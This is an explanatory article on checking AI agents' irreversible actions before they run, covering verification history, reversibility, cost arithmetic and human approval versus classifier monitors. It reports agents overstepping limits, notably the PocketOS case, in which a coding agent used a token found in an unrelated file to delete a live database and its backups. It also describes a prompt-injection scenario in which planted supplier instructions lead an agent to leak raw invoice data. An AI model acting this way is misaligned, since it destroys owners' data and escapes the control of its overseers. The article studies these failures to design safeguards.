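# Independent checks before AI systems take irreversible actions

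## AI actions, irreversible effects and checks: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, paying a bill through an outside service, or moving equipment such as a pump or a robot arm. Many of these actions are easy to reverse, but some are not, such as deleting an archive that has no backup or emptying a tank into a river. A pre-execution check is a decision, made after an agent proposes an action and before the action runs, to allow the action, block it or refer it to someone else. The idea is older than AI. Nuclear plants, air forces and space agencies have long had a second person check the first person's work, and part of the vocabulary comes from them.

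### From output to effect

Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The people who set up the agent give the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, an ordinary program surrounding the model extracts the tool's name and inputs and passes them on. Nothing happens outside the model until the program does this.

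An invented water company uses an AI agent to keep the pressure steady across a town. The model outputs a request to open valve 12 to 40 per cent. A program sends the request to the valve's controller, a motor turns the valve, and a sensor reports the new pressure. The program feeds this reading back to the model as text, and the model bases its next request on it. A check has to happen after the model makes a request and before the motor turns, while the action is still only a line of text.

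What counts as one action depends on the tool. A request to open a valve has one immediate effect. If the tool runs any command the model writes, a single request can contain a script that deletes ten thousand files. Which files it deletes may depend on something the request does not show, such as the folder the script runs in. A checker who reads only the request may understand it fully and still not know what it will do, which is why the action is first tried on a copy.

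With that step included, an action goes through five stages from proposal to effect. Suppose the water company's agent proposes to drain storage tank 4 for cleaning.

1. Propose. The agent issues the request to drain tank 4, and the surrounding program holds it back.
2. Check. A person, a fixed rule or another AI model looks at the request and allows it, blocks it or refers it.
3. Rehearse. The company runs the draining on a copy or model of the network and sees that, say, pressure on the hill falls by a fifth for two hours.
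4. Carry out. The program releases the request and the real valves open.
5. Compare. Staff or software set the measured pressure against the predicted pressure. The difference between the two is the residual.

These steps don't always follow the listed order. A person or system still has to decide whether the outcome a rehearsal predicts is acceptable, so a risky action may go through the checker twice, before the rehearsal and again with its result. A harmless action that uses few resources may skip the rehearsal.

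### Irreversible actions and the two errors of a check

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost within the time that matters. If the water company's agent deletes ten years of pressure readings and a copy from last night exists, staff can restore them. If the agent deletes the only copy, the deletion is irreversible, even if the company could rebuild the readings by hand from paper logs at a price it would never pay. An operator can reopen a closed valve in ten minutes, but if the valve feeds a hospital's dialysis unit, the interruption may harm patients before then.

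A pre-execution check has to happen before the action takes effect. A rule that refers every payment above 5,000 euros to the finance office is such a check, but a review of yesterday's payments is not, because the money has already gone. Unlike a permission, which settles in advance that the agent may make payments at all, a check applies to a specific payment to a specific account at a specific time. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a similar idea called a "prescript", a rule that a user must follow before getting access to an object, which leaves room for a person to judge whether the access is needed.

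Checks go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. (Other texts call them the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.) Written out:

miss rate = harmful actions let through ÷ all harmful actions proposed

false-alarm rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions proposed

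Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month, of which 20 would do harm. The check blocks 18 of these and misses 2, a miss rate of 10 per cent. It also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. An action that the check refers to a person counts as blocked or allowed depending on what the person decides.

Because the two rates have different denominators, a false-alarm rate of only 5 per cent can still leave staff reviewing mostly harmless actions. In the example, the check blocks 67 actions, and 49 of them, nearly three quarters, are harmless. Neither rate means much without the other. A check that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero, but it also stops the agent from doing any work.

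### Where independent verification comes from

An independent check is one whose errors are not tied to those of the system it checks, because its information, method or maker is different. The older term is independent verification. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for contractors at the department's nuclear and other sites, defines it as a check by a separate qualified person that an operation, or the position of a component, meets set criteria. The practice rests on the idea that even a skilled operator can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Someone who watches a colleague read the procedure, find the label and turn the valve will naturally assume that the colleague did it correctly, so the department prefers a verifier who was not there and who later walks through the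 procedure alone.

This works for a valve that someone can turn back. For acts where a mistake would cause immediate damage, such as fitting a temporary electrical connection that could shut down critical equipment, the guide has a second method, "concurrent dual verification". The operator and the verifier each identify the component on their own and agree on what to do, and then the operator acts while the verifier watches. This method more closely resembles a pre-execution check on an AI agent. But because the verifier is present and talks with the operator, it loses some of the separation that makes a check done afterwards trustworthy. Any check meant to be both before the act and independent of the actor faces the same difficulty.

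Military nuclear work has a stricter version, the two-person rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (1993) sets up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present so that no one person can perform an incorrect or unauthorized act on a nuclear weapon. Each of the two must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. It is a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with the weapon, whether or not anything happened. The Air Force's 2020 instruction on nuclear weapons safety still listed compliance with the two-person concept among every individual's duties. Offices and banks use a similar rule, separation of duties, under which the employee who requests a payment cannot also approve it.

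Aerospace brought independent checking to software. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the shuttle programme began using outside checkers for its flight software, partly on the advice of the commission that investigated the accident. According to an executive summary published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the programme later planned to end this arrangement by October 1992, when it cost $3.2 million a year of the roughly $100 million spent on software development and assurance. NASA dates its standing programme for independent verification and validation to 1993 and traces it to the Challenger commission and the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm.

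The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes verification, which shows that software matches its specification, from validation, which shows that it meets the operational goals. If a supervisor at the water company means tank 5 but types tank 4, the agent's request to drain tank 4 passes verification but should fail validation. The Council also took independence to be technical, managerial and financial, meaning that the checkers should have their own people and tools, reporting line and budget. It is much less clear what independence requires when the second checker is another AI model.

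### Digital models, shadows and twins

Operators of pumps, pipes and power lines often rehearse actions on a digital twin, a computer model of one particular real system that stays up to date by taking in data from that system. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) adds that a digital twin imitates the system's structure, context and behaviour, can predict, and informs decisions. It treats interaction in both directions between the real system and the copy as central. The term emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA, where it meant a detailed simulation that mirrored the life of one particular vehicle. It has since spread to farms, hospitals and cities, and several people told the Academies' committee that it has no agreed definition.

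Engineers often sort digital copies by the direction in which data flow automatically. This three-level scheme goes back to *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, a literature review by Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018).

| Type of copy | Real system to copy | Copy to real system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | by hand, if at all | by hand, if at all | a design drawing of a car on a computer |
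| Digital shadow | automatic | by hand, if at all | the speed and mileage on a car's digital dashboard |
| Digital twin | automatic | automatic | a model of a water network that also sets its valves |

The two car examples come from *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). When the car speeds up, the figure on the dashboard rises, but changing that figure would not change the car's speed. Under the paper's scheme, a change to a digital twin also changes the real thing it copies.

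Many so-called digital twins fall short of the third level. Kritzinger and colleagues found little literature on full twins and more on models and shadows. The term has been used loosely since, sometimes knowingly. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses "twin" for what is, by its own account, a shadow, on the ground that cybersecurity makes it highly unlikely that such a copy could control the system.

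When checking an agent, using "twin" loosely does little harm, and the strict usage is slightly awkward. The check is meant to stop the result of a rehearsal from passing straight into the real system, so a setup where a person reads the prediction and then decides is a shadow in the scheme of Kritzinger and colleagues. The National Academies would still count it as a twin, since they allow the return path to run through a human decision. The flow from the real system to the copy matters more. If it stops or never existed, the rehearsal reflects the system as it used to be or as its designers intended it. A divergence is a difference between the twin and the real system that changes what the rehearsal predicts.

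How up to date a digital twin must be depends on its use. The Academies' examples range from a wind farm controlled in real time to an aircraft engine whose twin takes in new data after each flight. For the water company, an hour-old model might be good enough for planning next week's cleaning but useless for responding to a burst main.

### Dry runs and staging copies

Many agents that only work with files and databases will never need a twin, because software offers simpler ways to rehearse. One is a dry run, a mode some tools support in which the tool reports what it would do without doing it. A dry run of a deletion lists the files that would be removed, so the agent or whoever checks it might see that the list has ten thousand entries when everyone expected forty. The great advantage of a dry run is that it works on the real system in its current state. But because nothing is actually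 deleted, it does not show what the deletion would trigger in other programs.

A staging copy is a second installation of the software, set up to resemble the live one, where people can run the action without affecting customers. If deleting a table breaks the billing program, it breaks only in the staging copy. Unlike a dry run, this test produces real effects, but the copy may differ from the live system, for example by holding last month's data or only a tenth of the customers. Staging also requires a system that people can install twice. A company can install a second copy of a database but not of a town's water mains, so rehearsals for those have to run on a model.

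## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone, and deciding which to check

On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the following day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging copy, it ran into a credential that did not match and responded by deleting a volume (a block of storage, like a virtual disk) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

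Deleting a volume required a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. There was no confirmation step. The volume held both the live database and the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

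On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces this message and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also reports that the customer is running again with all its data. But Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months,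 and an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss". Techzine's version matches what Crane described on the Saturday and omits the later recovery, so the data most likely came back on the third day. However, the evidence for a full recovery comes entirely from the two companies involved.

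The cause of the deletion is less certain than the headlines suggest. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that Crane's story relies heavily on this explanation. A model writes such an explanation after the fact, in answer to a question, so it can fit the events without describing what caused them. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", but that instruction does not appear in Crane's post. Crane and Railway agree on the request, the token and the result.

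### The same command, with different outcomes

Whether the deletion of the PocketOS volume could be undone depended on how it was requested. If Crane had deleted the volume by hand in Railway's web dashboard, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and he could have cancelled. The request came through the programming interface instead, so the deletion ran at once. Another customer had found this out eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes sending the same request by mistake for a volume with live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

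PocketOS sent the same request and its data came back. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable on screen. He does not say which copy the engineers used. Either way, whether the deletion was permanent depended on what Railway had stored and how hard its staff looked for it. After the incident, Railway changed the interface so that deletions by either route wait 48 hours, which gives customers time to cancel the same command that deleted PocketOS's data in April.

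Nor was the token only the agent's problem. Crane complains that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab answers that narrower ones existed, but that the token in question had access to the whole account and the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists four failures: a token with too much power, no confirmation for destructive requests, backups stored beside the data, and no human approval. Every one of them concerns the set-up around the model. (The commentary also calls the request "unauthenticated", which is a mistake. It carried a valid token, and that is why Railway's system accepted it.)

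Abdelwahab argues that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the interface treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't. This has some merit, but the customer antjanlaban reported personally picking the wrong one of two volumes. A system that turns a wrong identifier into a permanent loss will do so whether a person or an agent supplies it. An agent mostly adds speed and a readiness to use any token it finds.

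### Four questions for sorting actions

If reversibility depends on the set-up, a list of dangerous commands won't capture it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes sorting actions by three factors: their stakes, their reversibility, and the agent's "affordances", meaning how much its design allows it to do, such as picking its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. Its example table lists deleting data, sending communications and starting financial transactions as "irreversible". That is a sensible default for an organisation that knows nothing else about its systems, but one that knows more can ask four questions about each action an agent might propose.

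1. Who does it affect? Answer this from the identifier of the actual object, and never from the agent's description of it. If the object is the agent's own temporary folder, the sorting can stop here.
2. Does a copy survive that the action cannot reach? A backup in the same volume, or under the same token, goes when the original goes.
3. How long does undoing take, and what happens in the meantime? Three days without bookings hurt PocketOS's customers even if every record returned.
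4. What leaves your control? A message in someone else's inbox, money in someone else's account and water in a river are beyond any backup.

For the water company's agent, the answers might look like this.

| Proposed action | Surviving copy | Time to undo | Outside the company's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's temporary files | can be made again | minutes | nothing | undoable |
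| Delete pressure readings, with last night's copy in a separate account | yes, a day old | two hours | nothing | undoable, apart from one day's readings |
| Delete pressure readings, with the only copy in the same volume | none | never | nothing | irreversible |
| Close the valve that feeds the dialysis unit | does not apply | ten minutes | harm to patients | irreversible |
| Email 3,000 customers the wrong bill | does not help | never | the emails | irreversible |

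The two requests to delete pressure readings could have exactly the same text. The valve is the easiest case to misjudge, because nothing the company owns is damaged.

Answers to the second question, whether a copy would survive, need the most scrutiny. In May 2024 a mistake at Google Cloud, which did not involve AI, wiped the systems of a large Australian fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) recounts how copies in other regions did not stop the deletion, and how a backup with a separate provider saved the data. The copies in other regions protected the fund against a fire or a flood, but the provider's deletion hit all of them. A backup counts as a surviving copy only if neither the agent's credentials nor an error by the main provider can affect it, and if somebody has recently restored from it.

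Whether an action can be undone can change as the agent works. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup on Monday, which is harmless because the live data still exist, then deletes the live data on Tuesday, which looks harmless because the records still list the backup. If actions are sorted only once, in advance, both deletions pass. Reversibility therefore has to be judged from the state of the system when each action is proposed.

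Sometimes nobody will know the answer to one of the four questions. Railway's staff built the system, yet for more than a day they could not tell Crane whether his data was recoverable. When an answer is missing, it is safer to treat the action as irreversible until someone finds out. This means some extra checks on actions that turn out to be harmless, but the company can drop those checks once it has the answer.

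### Making actions undoable

An organisation can often move an action from the bottom of the table to the top without a checker, in one of a few standard ways.

A snapshot is a copy of an object's state, taken just before an action changes it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a design for agents that run programs on a computer, takes snapshots before destructive actions. It splits the agent into two processes. One runs the language model and can only propose actions, while the other, the engine, can act but contains no reasoning model. The engine first validates each proposal. If the action is destructive (overwriting or deleting a file, changing a configuration, writing to a database), a component named Chronicle then copies the affected object before the engine carries out the action. If a user or a monitoring alert later shows that the action did harm, the engine restores the old state. Fokou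 compares this with the logs that let a database roll back a faulty transaction. The snapshots are stored on the engine's side, where the agent can't reach them, a protection the PocketOS backups lacked.

Fokou overstates the case in writing that no action within the system's control is then truly irreversible. Restoring a file does not undo what people did based on the wrong version, and rolling a database back to noon also removes valid entries made at one o'clock. The engine must also recognise that an action is destructive, which is simple for a deletion but much harder for a script. Fokou's headline results are about blocking attacks, not how often restoration works.

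Soft deletion marks an object as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a set time. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours, and since April it has delayed the erasure of backups along with the volumes. Soft deletion helps only if restoring the object works and the agent has no credential that can erase it early. With such a credential, the agent can still erase the object by sending two requests instead of one. In the 2026 Railway forum post *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer described accidentally deleting a development database. The customer managed to attach the volume to a service again, and the system listed it as ready, but it kept its erasure date and the data, though still there, were inaccessible.

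A delay window does the same for actions that leave no object behind to restore. A mail server can hold an email for ten minutes, or a bank can send a payment at the end of the day, and anyone with the authority can cancel until then. Railway's dashboard similarly collects infrastructure changes in a list, and none takes effect until a person deploys them.

None of these methods helps once the email or payment has gone out. The recipient's provider has its own copy of the email, and a refund depends on the payee or the bank. A later apology or refund only partly makes up for the original action. Requests to outside services are harder to classify, because whether they can be reversed depends on the operator's rules, which may differ by route, as Railway's did, and may change without notice. Partnership on AI classes actions through outside services as conditionally reversible. Fokou groups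 such requests with sent emails and published messages as actions that may be impossible to roll back, and says the rules should require a person to approve them in advance. Fokou's view fits the PocketOS case better, because the agent sent its request to another company's interface, and a snapshot tool guarding only the files on the developer's machine would have had nothing to copy.

Later cases suggest these measures are still missing in many places. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. An AI agent with access to a production server also reportedly erased a television show's finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire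 edit weeks before release*.

### How many actions are irreversible

The best available count comes from Anthropic, which makes the model in the PocketOS case. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) from customer traffic through the company's public programming interface. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the data, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify each call. By its classification, 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

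That is about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample and about 270,000 calls with no sign of a person. Anthropic does not report how much these two groups overlap, which would be the most useful figure.

Anthropic acknowledges several limits to these figures. The 73 per cent is an upper bound. When staff compared Claude's labels with their own, its "no person involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when none was. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. It counts calls rather than deployments, so an agent that edits files all day counts for far more than one that sends a single contract. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Claude could not tell real actions from tests, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations. The researchers also saw each call in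 isolation, so an agent that removes a backup on Monday and the original on Tuesday would appear as two unrelated deletions.

The 0.8 per cent figure is uncertain for two further reasons. First, a share this small is sensitive to labelling errors. If the true share were 0.3 per cent and Claude mislabelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, the measured share would still be about 0.8 per cent. Errors in the other direction could just as easily hide a larger true share. Anthropic validated its figures against internal data where it could, which reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it. Second, Claude could judge only from the call and the text around it, which often doesn't show whether a backup exists in another account. The figure is therefore closer to the share of actions that look irreversible from that text than to the share that actually are.

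Even if the estimate is off by several times in either direction, irreversible actions would still be a small minority of what agents do, at least in this mix of work. This affects how much it would cost to check them.

### When a check pays

Every check costs money, but it saves money only when it stops a harmful action. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the check catches (one minus its miss rate), and L the unrecoverable loss if a harmful action goes through. Let c be the cost of one check, f the false-alarm rate, and B the cost of blocking a harmless action by mistake.

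Without a check, the expected loss per action is p·L. With one, the organisation pays c every time, still suffers the harmful actions that slip through, p·(1−d)·L, and loses (1−p)·f·B to false alarms. The check pays when the first figure is larger than the sum of the others, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·B

Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful and the check catches half of those. Each check costs $8 of somebody's time, and the check wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless actions, at a cost of $20 each. The right-hand side is then 8 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 20 = $8.99.

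| | L = $50,000 | L = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the check prevents, per action | $250.00 | $0.10 |
| Cost of the check, per action | $8.99 | $8.99 |
| Net effect, per action | gain of $241.01 | loss of $8.89 |

The same check, which misses half of all harmful actions, is worth its cost for the first kind of action but not for the other. With these figures, it breaks even when the loss at stake is about $1,800.

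An organisation rarely knows p, but often doesn't need to. When L is $50,000, the check is worth its cost if more than about one action in 2,800 is harmful. When L is $20, it is worth its cost only if more than 80 per cent of actions are harmful, and an agent that causes harm that often should be switched off.

If 8 of 1,000 actions, Anthropic's share, carry the $50,000 loss and the other 992 carry the $20 loss, checking all of them costs about $8,990 and prevents about $2,100 in losses. Checking only the 8 costs about $72 and prevents $2,000. Requiring approval for every action therefore loses money even for a company with a lot at stake, and sorting the actions first makes the check worth its cost.

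L is the loss that remains after any undoing, so a snapshot reduces the amount a check can save. Suppose a snapshot lets staff undo a harmful $50,000 deletion for $200 of work, but the restoration succeeds only nine times in ten. The average loss falls to 0.1 × 50,000 + 0.9 × 200 = $5,180, and a check that costs $8.99 still prevents about $26 of loss per action. If the restoration succeeds 99 times in 100, the average loss is $698, and the check prevents only about $3.50, so it is no longer worth its cost. A company can drop many checks if it practises its restorations, but it can't assume either success rate if it has never tried one.

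The formula uses the average loss, which understates the harm of a loss that would close the company, so a small firm should check at a lower threshold than the formula gives. It also uses the same p for every action. A request to delete storage with a token from an unrelated file is far more likely to be wrong than the average request, and a company that uses such signs to decide what to check will do better than one that uses a single p. Finally, d is not fixed, because people who approve many requests catch fewer errors.

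### The value of waiting

The formula assumes the company must choose now. Often it can also wait, and that option has a value of its own. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, which couldn't then be restored, or preserve it and keep the option of developing it later. If the decision-maker expects to learn more about what the area is worth, developing now gives up the chance to use that knowledge, so the benefits of development must be larger to justify it. They called this extra amount quasi-option value, and it exists even if the decision-maker isn't averse to risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, and showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often.

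A deletion works the same way. Suppose the water company's agent proposes to delete an archive that the company would otherwise store for another six months at $100 a month, so deleting it now would save $600. There is a 5 per cent chance that a regulator will ask for the archive, and failing to produce it would cost $10,000. The company will know within a month whether the regulator wants it.

- Deleting now is worth 600 − 0.05 × 10,000 = $100 on average.
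- Keeping the archive for the full six months is worth $0.
- Waiting a month, and deleting only if the regulator has no interest, is worth 0.95 × (600 − 100) = $475.

A company that compares only the first two will delete the archive and end up, on average, $375 worse off than if it had waited.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the wait. If we will know no more in a month than we do today, waiting only costs $100. So a 48-hour deletion window is of little use unless someone hears about the deletion. Railway emails the customer a link to restore the volume, and that email matters as much as the window. If it goes to an inbox that only the agent reads, the window only delays the deletion.

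### Objections: lost time and harmful delay

Anthropic argues in the same study that requiring people to approve every action will create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It bases this on how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns against 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that they are watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in fewer approvals, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion for the great majority of actions. Partnership on AI, which sells no such product, also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and can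 overwhelm the people who receive the alerts.

Watching an AI system and interrupting it only works if there is time to interrupt. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a person watching the screen would have needed to read the request, understand that the volume was the live one and reach the stop button before it ran. This kind of supervision suits actions that can be undone. The few that can't be undone need approval beforehand, and the objection that approvals add friction is much weaker when only eight actions in a thousand need one.

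The harder objection is that waiting can be irreversible too. Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that only one of the two choices is irreversible, but when a water main bursts, both are. If the agent proposes to shut the main, a wrong shutdown could cut off a hospital, while every minute spent waiting for approval floods more cellars. If the flood does $300 of damage a minute and approval takes ten minutes, the check costs about $3,000 instead of $8. With the other figures unchanged, the check is worth doing only if a wrong shutdown would cost more than about $600,000. Waiting can also be irreversible when the agent proposes to cut off an intruder's access to a network or stop a payment that is about to leave.

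The default response to an unanswered approval request has to depend on whether wrongly approving or wrongly refusing that particular action would be worse, and somebody has to decide this before the emergency. Fokou's design treats a request as refused if nobody answers within 300 seconds, on the reasoning that a refusal can at worst block a harmless action. That is right for deleting a database but wrong for a burst main, where the refused action would have limited the damage.

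Most emergencies allow some step that stops the damage and keeps both choices open. The agent can throttle the water main instead of shutting it, suspend the intruder's account instead of deleting it, or hold the payment instead of cancelling the contract. If staff approve these holding steps in advance, the agent can take them at once, and the decision about the irreversible action can wait ten minutes while staff find someone who knows where the hospital gets its water.

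## Asking a person to approve the action

An approval request is a check in which a person decides whether an action should go ahead before the system takes it. To decide well, that person needs to know the exact action, its target and its predicted effect, and to have enough time and the power to refuse.

Suppose a sensor reports a leak, and the water company's agent proposes to shut the main under Mill Road.

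| The approver needs | A poor request | A better request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | "Use the valve tool?" | Close valve 31 completely |
| Target | not shown | Valve 31, Mill Road main, live network |
| Predicted effect | not shown | No water for 212 homes and the dialysis unit; reopening takes ten minutes |
| Time | closes the valve after 30 seconds without an answer | throttles the valve and waits |
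| Power to refuse | "Allow" or "Always allow" | allow, refuse or change the action |

### What the request shows

Many real approval requests don't explain what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle users' files, found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. ("YOLO" means running an agent with all approvals switched off.) In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code inside the script.

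The predicted effect should include whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, suggests that toolmakers show this in the request, because actions of the same type can carry very different risks. The person approving could then tell apart the two deletions of pressure readings in the previous section, only one of which had a surviving copy.

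Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the content of a request matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so the request breaks the user's restriction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

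In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers each received one of four kinds of request and judged 12 proposals, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the request showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
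| The same facts, with one statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The first two columns of figures are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. From the shortest request to the fullest, the miss rate fell by more than half, while false alarms rose and reading time doubled. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of the last step, which only rearranged them, is less certain. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 both with and without the statement of combined effect.

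For irreversible actions, the fullest request is worth the extra reading time and false alarms. If one action in a hundred is harmful and each harmful action costs $50,000, as assumed earlier, the fullest request prevents about $154 more in losses per action than the shortest. It adds 17 seconds of reading and about a dollar in false alarms. If a harmful action costs $20, the fullest request prevents only six cents more. Both estimates assume that people would catch as many harmful actions at work as they did in the test. That is doubtful, because half the proposals in the test were harmful and the volunteers had no other task.

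The approval also has to cover the action that runs. If the agent changes the file or the recipient after the person clicks "allow", the approval no longer applies, and Hossain and colleagues say the program should check again whenever the inputs change. Some systems let the approver edit the action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a human operator, who changes its inputs or adds context before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report on what AI safety research should tackle next. This makes it easier to refuse a flawed action, because an approver who can only say yes or no may accept one to keep the work moving.

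### The experiment with 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the largest test of human approval. Claude Code had by default asked its user to approve commands one at a time. Auto mode instead sends each command to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks it. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as an average user responding to approval requests.

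In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor took part in what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed an obviously dangerous command instead of its real text, and the vendor logged each tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran. A classifier judged the same commands.

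| | Testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked, of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89.0%) |
| Blocked when the other allowed it | 6 | 800 |
| Over the session | about 17% early on, about 5% after 50 or more requests | no change |

The testers' miss rate was 86.4 per cent. The classifier's was 11.0 per cent, and both sides let through 110 of the commands.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is the clearest figure available for approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in as requests pile up. Its effect on the value of a check is large. In the previous section's example, a check that catches half of all harmful actions breaks even when about $1,800 is at stake. With the other costs unchanged, one that catches 17 per cent needs about $5,300 at stake, and one that catches 5 per cent needs about $18,000. (A tired reviewer also spends less time on each request, which brings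 these thresholds down somewhat.)

The fall may not be due to fatigue alone. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, not the same person over time. Someone who clicks quickly reaches fifty requests sooner, and may have been careless from the start. Knowing how Anthropic chose the moment of the swap would settle this, but it does not explain its method. Fatigue is also the smaller part of the problem, since testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in the session.

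The testers had little reason to care, because the project was not theirs, no customer would lose a booking, and approving quickly let them finish sooner. The owner of a live database might look harder, so 13.6 per cent may well be too low for people guarding their own systems, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

It also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, so a check that blocked everything would have scored best. Chance is a minor concern, because with this many testers it would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way.

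Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps, but the announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether the selection favored the classifier. Even so, a modest bias in the selection could not explain a gap of 800 commands to 6.

Some evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from customers who allow this. In 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Unlike the testers, these users had their own projects at stake. But they chose their own mode, so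 the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the percentages cover only sessions that had already been flagged.

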